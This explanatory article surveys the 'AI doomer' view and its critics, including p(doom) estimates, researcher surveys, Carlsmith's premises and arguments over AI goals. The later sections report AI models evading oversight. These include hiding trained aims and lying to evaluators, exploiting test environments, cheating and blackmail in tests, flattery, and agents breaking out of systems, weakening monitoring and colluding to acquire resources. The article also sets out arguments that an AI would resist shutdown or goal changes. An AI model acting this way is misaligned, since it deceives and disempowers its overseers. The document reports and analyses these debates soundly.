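# AI doomers: the people who expect AI to cause human extinction, and their critics

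## Who is called an AI doomer and how likely they think extinction is

"AI doomer" is a label, often a hostile one, for someone who thinks artificial intelligence is likely to cause human extinction. People also use it loosely for anyone who worries about that risk. The best-known people called doomers are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer and researcher, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They fear superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans at almost every mental task, which nobody has built yet. They expect that whoever builds it will fail at alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match what its makers or humanity intend, and that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone.

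Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, at the age of twenty, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. He assumed that a mind much smarter than ours would also be morally wiser. Within a few years he had dropped that assumption and decided that a superintelligence would be dangerous unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. The institute then turned to that problem, and it took its present name in 2013.

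By the early 2020s Yudkowsky thought the effort had failed. On 1 April 2022 he posted what he called MIRI's new strategy, "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but Yudkowsky's pessimism has not shifted since. He wrote that survival was "unattainable", but advised people to keep working for it and to score themselves by how much they raised the logarithm of humanity's odds. Moving the odds of survival from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 therefore earns as much dignity as moving them from 1:1 to 2:1, because both double the odds. He meant the scoring to keep despairing people from giving up or trying something reckless.

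The post circulated mainly among people who already followed the subject. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought Yudkowsky a far larger audience. In February 2023 he appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, whose hosts titled the episode "We're All Gonna Die". Lex Fridman interviewed him in March and Dwarkesh Patel in April, each for more than three hours. He also reached the general press that March with an article in TIME calling for a worldwide halt. A Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about the article's prediction at a briefing, and there was some laughter.

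Over the next two months, prominent AI researchers and executives voiced the same worry. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google at the start of May and began to speak publicly about the danger. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability of extinction and doesn't call for a halt to AI development, which is largely why people who disagreed about both could sign it.

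In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares set out their own, much stronger view for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states their thesis. The New York Times had recently called Yudkowsky "AI's prophet of doom". The newspaper's reviewer, Stephen Marche, compared the book to being with annoying students on mushrooms, according to *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025). Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, was more sympathetic but remained unconvinced, calling extinction possible but "probably very unlikely" and the argument irritating because nobody could disprove it.

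The next surge began with an insider. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. People were receptive because both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Coxon also wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that senior staff use milder words with the press. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post along with warnings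 from other insiders.

Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. He called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure around it, but did not call it fake, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He described researchers who see the danger but continue because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher, also backed the warning, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

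In a poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. This is a milder view than doomerism. Another September poll, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. Hubinger and Yudkowsky both say publicly that AI could kill every human being, but their estimates of the chance are very far apart, even though Hubinger once worked at MIRI.

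### What a p(doom) figure means

P(doom) is the usual shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who give a figure are often answering different questions, so two figures are comparable only if they refer to the same event, use the same deadline and assume the same conditions.

Estimates of AI risk can cover different events and deadlines. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes a November 2026 post in which Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would prevent people from going about life normally. That event includes enslavement, released bioweapons and the start of major wars as well as death. Hubinger's estimate is for the death of all humans, which he puts at over 10% within a decade. One person could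 hold both estimates without contradiction, even though Shlegeris's probability is about twice as high for a tenth of the time, because his covers more outcomes.

The conditions attached to an estimate matter as much. Suppose someone thinks that a superintelligence would kill everyone with probability 0.9, and that there is an even chance that someone will build one this century. If that is the only route to catastrophe, their unconditional figure for the century is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim of this sort. A reader could accept it and still have a low p(doom) if they expect governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Reporters can easily add or drop conditions. Hubinger's post, as Stanciuc quotes it, attaches none to his figure, but Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says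 There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports him as saying that present risks are low and that the 10% applies if there are no proper safeguards.

Most published figures lack at least one of the three. Several of the figures below come from *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), an essay by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a critic of the doomers, reports Alexander's own range in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind, put his estimate at about even in a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, called his own figure "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

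| Person | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky (by 2025) | 99.5% | AI kills the journalist Kevin Roose | none given | none given | Kraus |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI (reported 2026) | about 80% | AI kills everyone | none given | none given | Alexander |
| Geoffrey Irving (October 2026) | about 50% | everyone dies | none given | none given; the cause is smarter-than-human AI | Irving |
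| Scott Alexander (reported November 2026) | one in five to one in three | AI extinguishes humanity | none given | none given | Pinker |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2023) | 10% to 50% | AI destroys humanity | none given | none given | Alexander |
| Evan Hubinger (September 2026) | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | disputed, as above | Stanciuc |
| Neel Nanda (reported 2026) | at least 10% | human extinction | none given | none given | The Jerusalem Post |

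Yudkowsky's number is unusually high and hard to take literally. He told Roose, a New York Times columnist, that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Taken literally, that leaves a 0.5% chance that Roose dies of something else first. An American man of about forty has roughly a one in 400 chance of dying in any given year, so his risk of dying from ordinary causes would reach 0.5% in about two years. Yudkowsky has not committed to a date that close. The figure makes better sense as an emphatic way of saying that he sees almost no chance of survival.

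### What AI researchers answered

People who volunteer a number in public are not a fair sample of the field. The best evidence on wider opinion comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. Its 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, asked them how fast they expected AI to progress and what effects it would have. Alexander reports that over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The quoted outcome would include a future in which humans live on with no say in anything. Alexander guesses that the numbers would be higher today.

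The round before it, in autumn 2023, had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. There were four versions, one with a hundred-year deadline, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the answers as similar. However, the median was 5% for AI causing the catastrophe by any route, and 10% for the narrower case in which the cause is human inability to control AI. These answers are inconsistent, because the narrower case cannot be more likely than the broader one. Different respondents saw different versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the change of wording doubled the typical answer.

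The median respondent gave extinction a 5% chance, so at least half the sample gave 5% or more. Albergotti's article originally misreported this as 5% of AI researchers believing the technology will lead to extinction, and Semafor corrected it.

Who chose to answer may also have skewed the results. When Grace posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on an online forum, a commenter objected that only 15% of the researchers contacted had responded, and that people unworried by AI risk may have ignored the invitation, which would push the results up. Grace's team had tried to prevent this by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague about the questions. The survey can't measure the share of worried researchers to within a few percentage points, but it does make it hard to call a one in ten estimate a fringe position.

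### Multiplying the steps

Most of these figures are overall judgements, published without any calculation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained how he reached his in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, which remains the standard example. He estimated the probability that AI that seeks power against its makers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the path to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones hold.

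| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People become able, at a bearable cost, to build AI that plans, understands its strategic situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 0.65 | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 0.80 | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 0.65 | 14% |
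| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 5.4% |
| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5.1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about 5%. He later raised his estimate to above 10%. Part of such a rise can happen without any new pessimism about alignment. A reader in late 2026 who treats the first two premises as certain and keeps Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four gets 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. Assigning 0.95 to every premise gives about 74%. Estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers span an even wider range, from well below one in a million (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than three in four (Soares, using the same premises).

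Yudkowsky objects to this method, which he says invites the "multiple-stage fallacy". Anyone can make an outcome look improbable by listing enough stages and giving each a modest-sounding probability. His favourite example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump about an even chance at each, and put his overall chance near 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky argues that Silver set the odds for later hurdles without considering what clearing the earlier ones would show. A candidate who had cleared four would be stronger than Silver had supposed, and should be favoured to clear the fifth. Yudkowsky adds that people are reluctant to assign a probability of 0.95 even when it is warranted, and that they tend to forget other routes to the same outcome.

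Carlsmith's premises are explicitly conditional, so the first charge does not refute him, though he may still have updated too little from one step to the next. The complaint about other routes is more serious, because it concerns which steps to list. Soares has argued that it is survival that needs many things to go right. Suppose it needs six, each with an 80% chance given the ones before. Then the chance of survival is about 26% and the chance of doom about 74%, the same chance of doom as six steps towards catastrophe at 95% each. Neither 80% nor 95% sounds extreme, so much of the disagreement comes from the choice of which steps to list.

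Pinker, who has doubted such scenarios in print since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, notes drily that Alexander's range makes extinction likelier than betting markets make Marco Rubio's nomination in 2028. Those markets will settle, and traders who misjudged Rubio will lose money, but nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction. The survey's 5% and 10% medians suggest that even experts have no stable quantity in mind. That matters less for a loose claim like Hubinger's "over 10%", which commits him to little more than taking the possibility seriously. It matters most for the most exact figure, 99.5%, which leaves one chance in 200 of survival. A 95% chance of doom would leave one in 20, and it is hard to see what evidence could separate the two.

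## Why they expect advanced AI to end up with the wrong goals

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their pessimism at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives a shorter version of the argument. They argue that AI can become far more capable than people, that companies train it by a process they don't fully understand, and that training for success produces systems that pursue outcomes persistently. They say those outcomes will differ from the ones the companies intended, and that almost any unintended goal would give a powerful enough AI a reason to take resources and control away from humans. The conclusion depends on all of these claims, so a critic needs to refute only one, and different critics dispute different claims.

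### Whether AI can far exceed human ability

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The human birth canal limits the size of the brain, but engineers can often get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero began with no knowledge of how people play the board game Go and surpassed every human player in three days.

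Pinker thinks this misunderstands what intelligence is. When Alexander challenged him on X to a public debate, Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (September 2026) and gave his arguments there instead. He wrote that doomers imagine intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals through dull and smart humans to an all-knowing superintelligence. He holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

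Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied in October that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass humans. He also cited a 2022 debate in which Pinker guessed that larger models wouldn't get past GPT-3's failure to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 did so easily, and by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. On whether intelligence is one quantity, Alexander pointed out that mental abilities rise and fall together in humans, rats and other animals, and that the AI models best at translation also tend to be best at sonnets and political forecasting. He accepted that progress will level off somewhere, but knew of no argument that it will do so at human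 ability.

Alexander argues better than Pinker on whether AI can surpass humans. In the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) asks of Alexander's smarter-than-human machine, "Smarter at what?" MIRI's answer is economic, scientific and military work. An AI could beat people at all three even if it were a patchwork of mechanisms.

Pinker's point about experiment is stronger. A computer can play millions of games of Go against itself or check a proof by computation alone, but it can't find out how a drug affects a patient that way. MIRI concedes that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times faster than ours would not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster, because tests take time, though it expects careful planning and simulation to reduce the number of tests. The need for experiments limits how fast a superintelligence could change the world,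 but it gives little reason to think that nobody can build one.

### Grown, not crafted

In ordinary software, a programmer wrote the instructions that the computer follows. Yudkowsky and Soares say that modern AI is "grown, not crafted". A language model is a network of billions of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. In the first stage of training, the network guesses the next word of a text and the computer measures the error. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and adjusts it:

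new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

If the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. Companies repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times. Later, in reinforcement learning, they give the model tasks and strengthen whatever earned high scores. Engineers choose the data, the scoring and the procedure, but they don't choose what any particular weight is for, and they can't read the model's goals from the weights.

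Specialists largely accept this description. In an interview that MIRI quotes, Hinton compared designing the learning algorithm to "designing the principle of evolution". Neel Nanda, who led DeepMind's research into how networks work internally, wrote in 2024 that it was "absolutely ridiculous" to conclude from some progress in that field that the problem was under control.

Researchers do understand some of what happens inside a model. In May 2024, Anthropic found the pattern of activity that represented the Golden Gate Bridge in its Claude model and used it to make the model bring up the bridge in its answers. Finding a model's goals is harder than finding a concept, because researchers would have to know what the model would do with its concepts in situations that nobody has tried.

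### Whether AI can want anything

When Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI wants something, they mean that it reliably steers events towards some outcome and adapts when something gets in the way, whether or not it has feelings (the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*). MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent and finds another plan if the opponent blocks its first. A human player can be sure of losing to it without being able to predict its moves.

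They argue that training an AI to succeed at long, difficult tasks will produce this behaviour far outside chess. Another page of the supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, gives the example of an AI that has to cure ageing. It would need to work out what it didn't know, run experiments and carry on when they failed, so training that rewards finding the cure would also reward persistence.

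They see an early case in o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a hacking exercise, testers asked it to retrieve a secret from a server that, by mistake, wasn't running. The model found a weakness in the system that hosted the test and used it to start the server with a command that printed the secret. OpenAI had trained it to solve problems in general, not specifically to hack.

Many people first respond that software has no wants. Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician and Fields Medal winner, made this his main argument in a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now counts his earlier arguments among those that come to mind first and already have well-known rejoinders. He has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, but he remains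 very unsure how worried to be. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, still defends a version of the objection. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) says that every intelligence we have known came from biological evolution, and that this has shaped our intuitions about intelligence.

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a software company, debated Yudkowsky in November 2024 and questioned whether wanting is a fact about a system or only a way of describing it. We could say that a falling rock wants to reach the ground, or just describe the forces on it. The usual answer is that describing the chess program Stockfish as trying to win helps us predict the result of a game even when we can't foresee the moves, whereas saying what a rock wants adds nothing to the physics. According to Gowers, Yudkowsky found the conversation valuable but unsatisfying.

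The behavioural definition answers the objection about feelings, but it doesn't show that a capable AI will have goals of its own. Stockfish's skill is separate from its goal, since if a programmer reversed the scores it gives to positions, the same search would look for ways to lose. An AI could likewise be very good at working out how to achieve whatever a user asks for, and pursue nothing when nobody asks. Companies are narrowing this gap by selling agents that take a goal and work on it for hours, but an agent that persists with a user's goal is still far from having its own.

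### Why the goals might be wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares cite evolution as evidence that training can instil goals nobody intended. Natural selection favoured animals that passed on their genes, but it didn't produce animals that set out to do so. Squirrels hoard nuts because they have an urge to, plausibly without knowing that the nuts will feed them in winter. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from the supplement, explains that such an instinct could evolve far more easily than a brain that plans for winter. Similarly, a liking for sugar and fat led our ancestors to nutritious food, until people became clever enough to invent junk food. Birth control later weakened the link between sex and reproduction in much the same way.

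Doomers expect gradient descent to reinforce whatever is easiest to find that improves the score. Their best current example is flattery. Training often rewarded chatbots for flattering the user, and some ended up with what looks like an urge to flatter. These chatbots kept flattering even people who were sliding into psychosis, and doomers argue that a chatbot that cared about its users would have stopped.

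According to the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence need not bring moral wisdom, so a superintelligence might not drop a pointless goal. Yudkowsky himself once assumed that intelligence would bring moral wisdom. Bostrom (2012), who named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and holds that almost any level of it could in principle go with almost any final goal. In *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind that cares only about making tiny titanium cubes. It could pass a written ethics exam and still make cubes, because its knowledge of ethics would not affect its choices.

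Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, notes that the thesis concerns which minds are logically possible, not how easy any of them would be to build, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree. The thesis removes one reason for comfort, but it doesn't show that AI will probably have bad goals. That claim has to rest on how training works, and so largely on the comparison with evolution.

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, disputed that comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a reply to the Bankless interview. That November he and Nora Belrose, who led research on the inner workings of networks at the nonprofit EleutherAI, expanded the argument in *AI is easy to control*. Evolution could change only our genes, which set up a brain that then learned for itself. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network, using an exact calculation of how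 each one affects the score. Developers can also copy a network, run it in any situation they like and edit its activity as it runs. Parents can't do any of this to a child's brain, yet most children turn out decent. Pope and Belrose add that the text models learn from is full of human values, so a model should absorb them early, before it can do anything dangerous.

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works to automate jobs, made a similar case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They have a commercial interest in the answer. They compare gradient descent to human learning, which also acts directly on the connections in a brain. They argue that a child raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably grow up thinking so too, and that in that sense "you do get what you train for". S.K., who reposted the essay with rebuttals on the forum LessWrong,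 answers that people raised to condemn extramarital sex have it anyway.

They also complain that the book offers little evidence. Its main chapter on misaligned goals, they say, has about 800 words of dialogue between aliens and over 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, but almost no research on real models. The supplement does list real misconduct, such as Claude models cheating on coding tasks and resorting to blackmail in a test, and xAI's Grok chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler". Mechanize's founders reply that all of this is recognisably human, so it isn't evidence of alien drives. S.K. counters that a version of ChatGPT became obsessed with spirals and had users post about them on Reddit, and adds that human drives would be little comfort, since humans have committed genocide.

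These criticisms badly weaken the evolution analogy as a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, and a comparison with one very different process can't support that much confidence. But precise control over a network doesn't guarantee the intended goal either. Suppose human raters approve 1,000 answers, each of which both helped and pleased the rater. A model that aims to help and a model that aims to please would get the same marks, so the marks would provide no basis for gradient descent, however precise, to favor one over the other. The supplement mentions this problem of ambiguous training data only briefly, but it is a stronger argument than the squirrel example because it doesn't depend on training being like evolution.

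### Why almost any wrong goal could be dangerous

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same sub-goals. Suppose an AI has a harmless-sounding goal, such as only making titanium cubes, and has an 80% chance of achieving it if it keeps running but a 10% chance if someone switches it off. Staying on adds 70 percentage points, so the AI has a reason to prevent the switch-off unless resisting would reduce its chance of success by more than that. This would be true of any goal with the same odds. The AI also has a reason to resist changes to its goals, since it will probably make fewer cubes if it stops wanting them, and a reason to acquire resources, since they help with most goals.

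In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the danger comes from indifference rather than malice. MIRI compares this to builders digging up the crabgrass on a construction site without hating it. Humans use land, energy and materials that an AI could put to other purposes, and they might also build a rival AI.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has long denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He attributes that wish to our evolution as a social species, and likes to cite orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and don't try to dominate each other. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on natural selection and AI, describes this as a general argument among optimists, who hold that systems which did not evolve need not share our lust for power. The argument is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to be ambitious by nature,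 but it doesn't address instrumental convergence, which requires no wish to dominate. For example, the chess program Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because doing so helps it win.

LeCun's more relevant argument is that engineers will choose an AI's objectives and can build in guardrails. If he is right, the previous step of the doomers' argument fails and instrumental convergence hardly matters.

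In June 2023 LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, faced Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark at the Munk Debate in Toronto. LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Mitchell called the extinction scenarios speculative and a distraction from harms that AI already causes. She also found it incoherent to imagine a machine intelligent enough to outwit humanity but without the common sense to see that its makers did not want to die.

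That objection works against the older stories in which an AI carries out a badly worded order to the letter, since language models usually grasp what people mean. But MIRI expects a different kind of catastrophe, because it thinks developers can't reliably give an AI any goal, well worded or not, and that an AI could understand its makers' wishes perfectly without caring about them. The audience's support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% after it, which made LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, the winners under the Munk rules.

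*Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a philosophical review of the case for catastrophic risk, presents the argument about power-seeking as holding only under certain assumptions. One important assumption concerns the kind of goal the AI has. Bostrom's account of self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, and Yudkowsky and Soares write of open-ended preferences that nothing ever fully satisfies. An agent whose only goal is to book a flight by noon has little use for extra power stations. Instrumental convergence therefore makes a wide range of goals dangerous, but it is an empirical question how many of the goals that training produces fall in that range.

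### What recent AI systems suggest

If training left a model with a goal its makers never intended, they might not notice. MIRI cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper of January 2024, in which researchers gave a model secret instructions during training. The model did not reveal them during evaluations, and it worked out, not very competently, when to lie to its evaluators to improve its chances of release. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, found similar behavior in o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

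The Anthropic result supports the doomers' claim that a model can hide an aim from the people testing it. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such an aim, because the researchers planted this one. Testing whether it does would require separating the two aims in the 1,000-answer example. Researchers could teach a model that its grader wants one thing and its users want another, see which it tries to please, and repeat the test on versions with more and less training. If more training made the model more likely to favour the grader, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. It would also partly support their critics, because pleasing the grader is a predictable aim, unlike making titanium cubes.

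In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents acted against instructions or went well beyond them. Some got into outside computer systems, and some weakened the company's own safety monitoring. These cases fit the claim about persistence best, since an agent that treats a restriction as another obstacle behaves much as Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. They are weaker evidence of alien goals, because an agent that breaks rules to finish its assigned task is still pursuing its user's goal, but without the limits the user took for granted. That could be disastrous in a superintelligence, but it is a more familiar fault than the one the book describes, and developers can see it and train against it.

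AI models are mostly helpful in ordinary use, which counts against these arguments. Mechanize's founders point out that millions of people use them every day, in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies trained the models over and over until they acted friendly, so friendly behaviour reveals little about their underlying goals. Mechanize's founders compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office.

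Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model with good goals would behave well in 99% of conversations, and a model that had only learned to act well would do so in 95%. One good conversation then multiplies the odds in favour of good goals by 99/95, or about 1.04. Millions of similar conversations don't each multiply the odds by that much again, because they are all with the same few models and test much the same thing. The doomers are right that friendly chat is weak evidence about a superintelligence, but it still counts slightly against them, and explaining it away adds nothing to their own case. That case has to rest on tests where the two kinds of model would behave differently, such as one where what a model's grader rewards conflicts with what its users want.

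## Why they think there is only one try and want AI development halted

Researchers can test an alignment method only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone. Eventually someone will rely on that method for AI that is strong enough, and if it fails then, nobody will be left to fix it. In his June 2022 post *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky calls that first use the "first critical try" and traces most of the danger to it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI as capable as people in every area.)

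He thinks alignment is possible. He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future with all the simple ideas that work, and that with unlimited retries they could find those ideas themselves in a hundred years. He would also settle for an AI that performed one world-changing task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

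Good behaviour in a weak AI may not carry over to a stronger one, because the stronger one has options that the weak one lacked, such as a real opportunity to overpower its operators. Some problems may also appear late. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its programmers. If this problem emerges midway through the sequence of a superintelligence's alignment problems, about half of them will emerge only after the AI has started hiding things.

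In mid-2022, Soares added the idea of a "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI's abilities generalise widely but its alignment does not. He argues that mistaken beliefs in any field lead to failures that expose them, as when a bridge falls down because its engineer was wrong about steel. He thinks nothing similar corrects mistaken goals, since an AI with the wrong goal can predict and plan as well as one with the right goal. A method that kept a weak AI aligned might therefore stop working just as the AI became competent at everything.

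The argument depends on a sharp break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to be fatal. Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect one, and guesses that they are thinking of the jump from chimpanzee to human intelligence. If ability rises in small steps instead, each new AI will closely resemble one that researchers have already tested. There would still be a first AI whose failure was fatal, but its makers would know far more about it.

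### How sudden the change would be

Yudkowsky argued for a sudden jump in AI ability as early as 2008, in a debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He expected an intelligence explosion, in which an AI good at AI research improves itself and each new version is better at making the next improvement. One project could then go from below human ability to far beyond everyone else in weeks or less. Hanson replied that growth comes from many innovations, spread across firms that buy, copy and leak them. He thought machine intelligence might make the world economy double within weeks, but he expected the gains to spread widely, as they had after farming and industry began, so no single system would get far ahead.

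Hanson was closer to right about who would build advanced AI. Yudkowsky had expected it to come from a small group, but it came from a large industry with several rival leaders. Yudkowsky has cited AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go without human games, as evidence for his side. Language models fit his view less well because they first learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

In late 2021 MIRI hosted and published a series of online conversations. Yudkowsky's main opponent on how fast AI would advance was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI. Christiano had earlier predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, so people would see AI transforming the economy before the most dangerous systems arrived. Yudkowsky thought the end could come before AI had much effect on the economy. They struggled to find a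 near-term event they disagreed about, and eventually chose whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given the event at least twice the probability, the result should at least double the odds one assigns to his view over Christiano's. This is a modest gain, and both men had thought the event unlikely.

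Christiano answered "AGI Ruin" within weeks, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He agreed that humanity has to get alignment right on the first critical try, but accused Yudkowsky of moving from that to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn from experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, he wrote, and they can study deception in AI that is too weak to do harm. He argued that later problems hardly matter unless researchers solve deception, and that solving it would let them see those problems coming. He also expected companies to keep training AI as its ability rose, with no great leap from a weak system to a strong one. He expected AI to speed up alignment research before it could double the pace of AI research in general.

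His own worry was that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it is too late. Gradual progress, in his sense, could still be very fast. He thought the world might take years, or possibly only months, to go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable.

George Hotz, known for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, again challenged Yudkowsky on how fast AI would advance, in a live debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023. Hotz called an overnight explosion an extraordinary claim without extraordinary evidence. He also expected that there would be many powerful AIs, competing with each other and unable to trust each other enough to unite against humans. Yudkowsky answered that his conclusion doesn't need an overnight explosion, only that AIs eventually become far enough ahead of humans in ability. He argued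 that sufficiently intelligent AIs would see that fighting wastes resources and would find a way to strike a deal among themselves that didn't include humans.

Christiano had already rejected part of that answer. He doubted that early AIs could verify each other's intentions by reading each other's code, since the code would be a mess. In any case, developers need not count on rivalry, because they can train one AI to find flaws in another's proposals and reward it when it does. Some evidence on cooperation between AIs came in the summer of 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how swarms of agents at OpenAI coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. This counts against the expectation that AIs naturally act alone, but it is weaker evidence about Hotz's case, because these agents all came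 from one company.

### Faster progress and Christiano's new estimate

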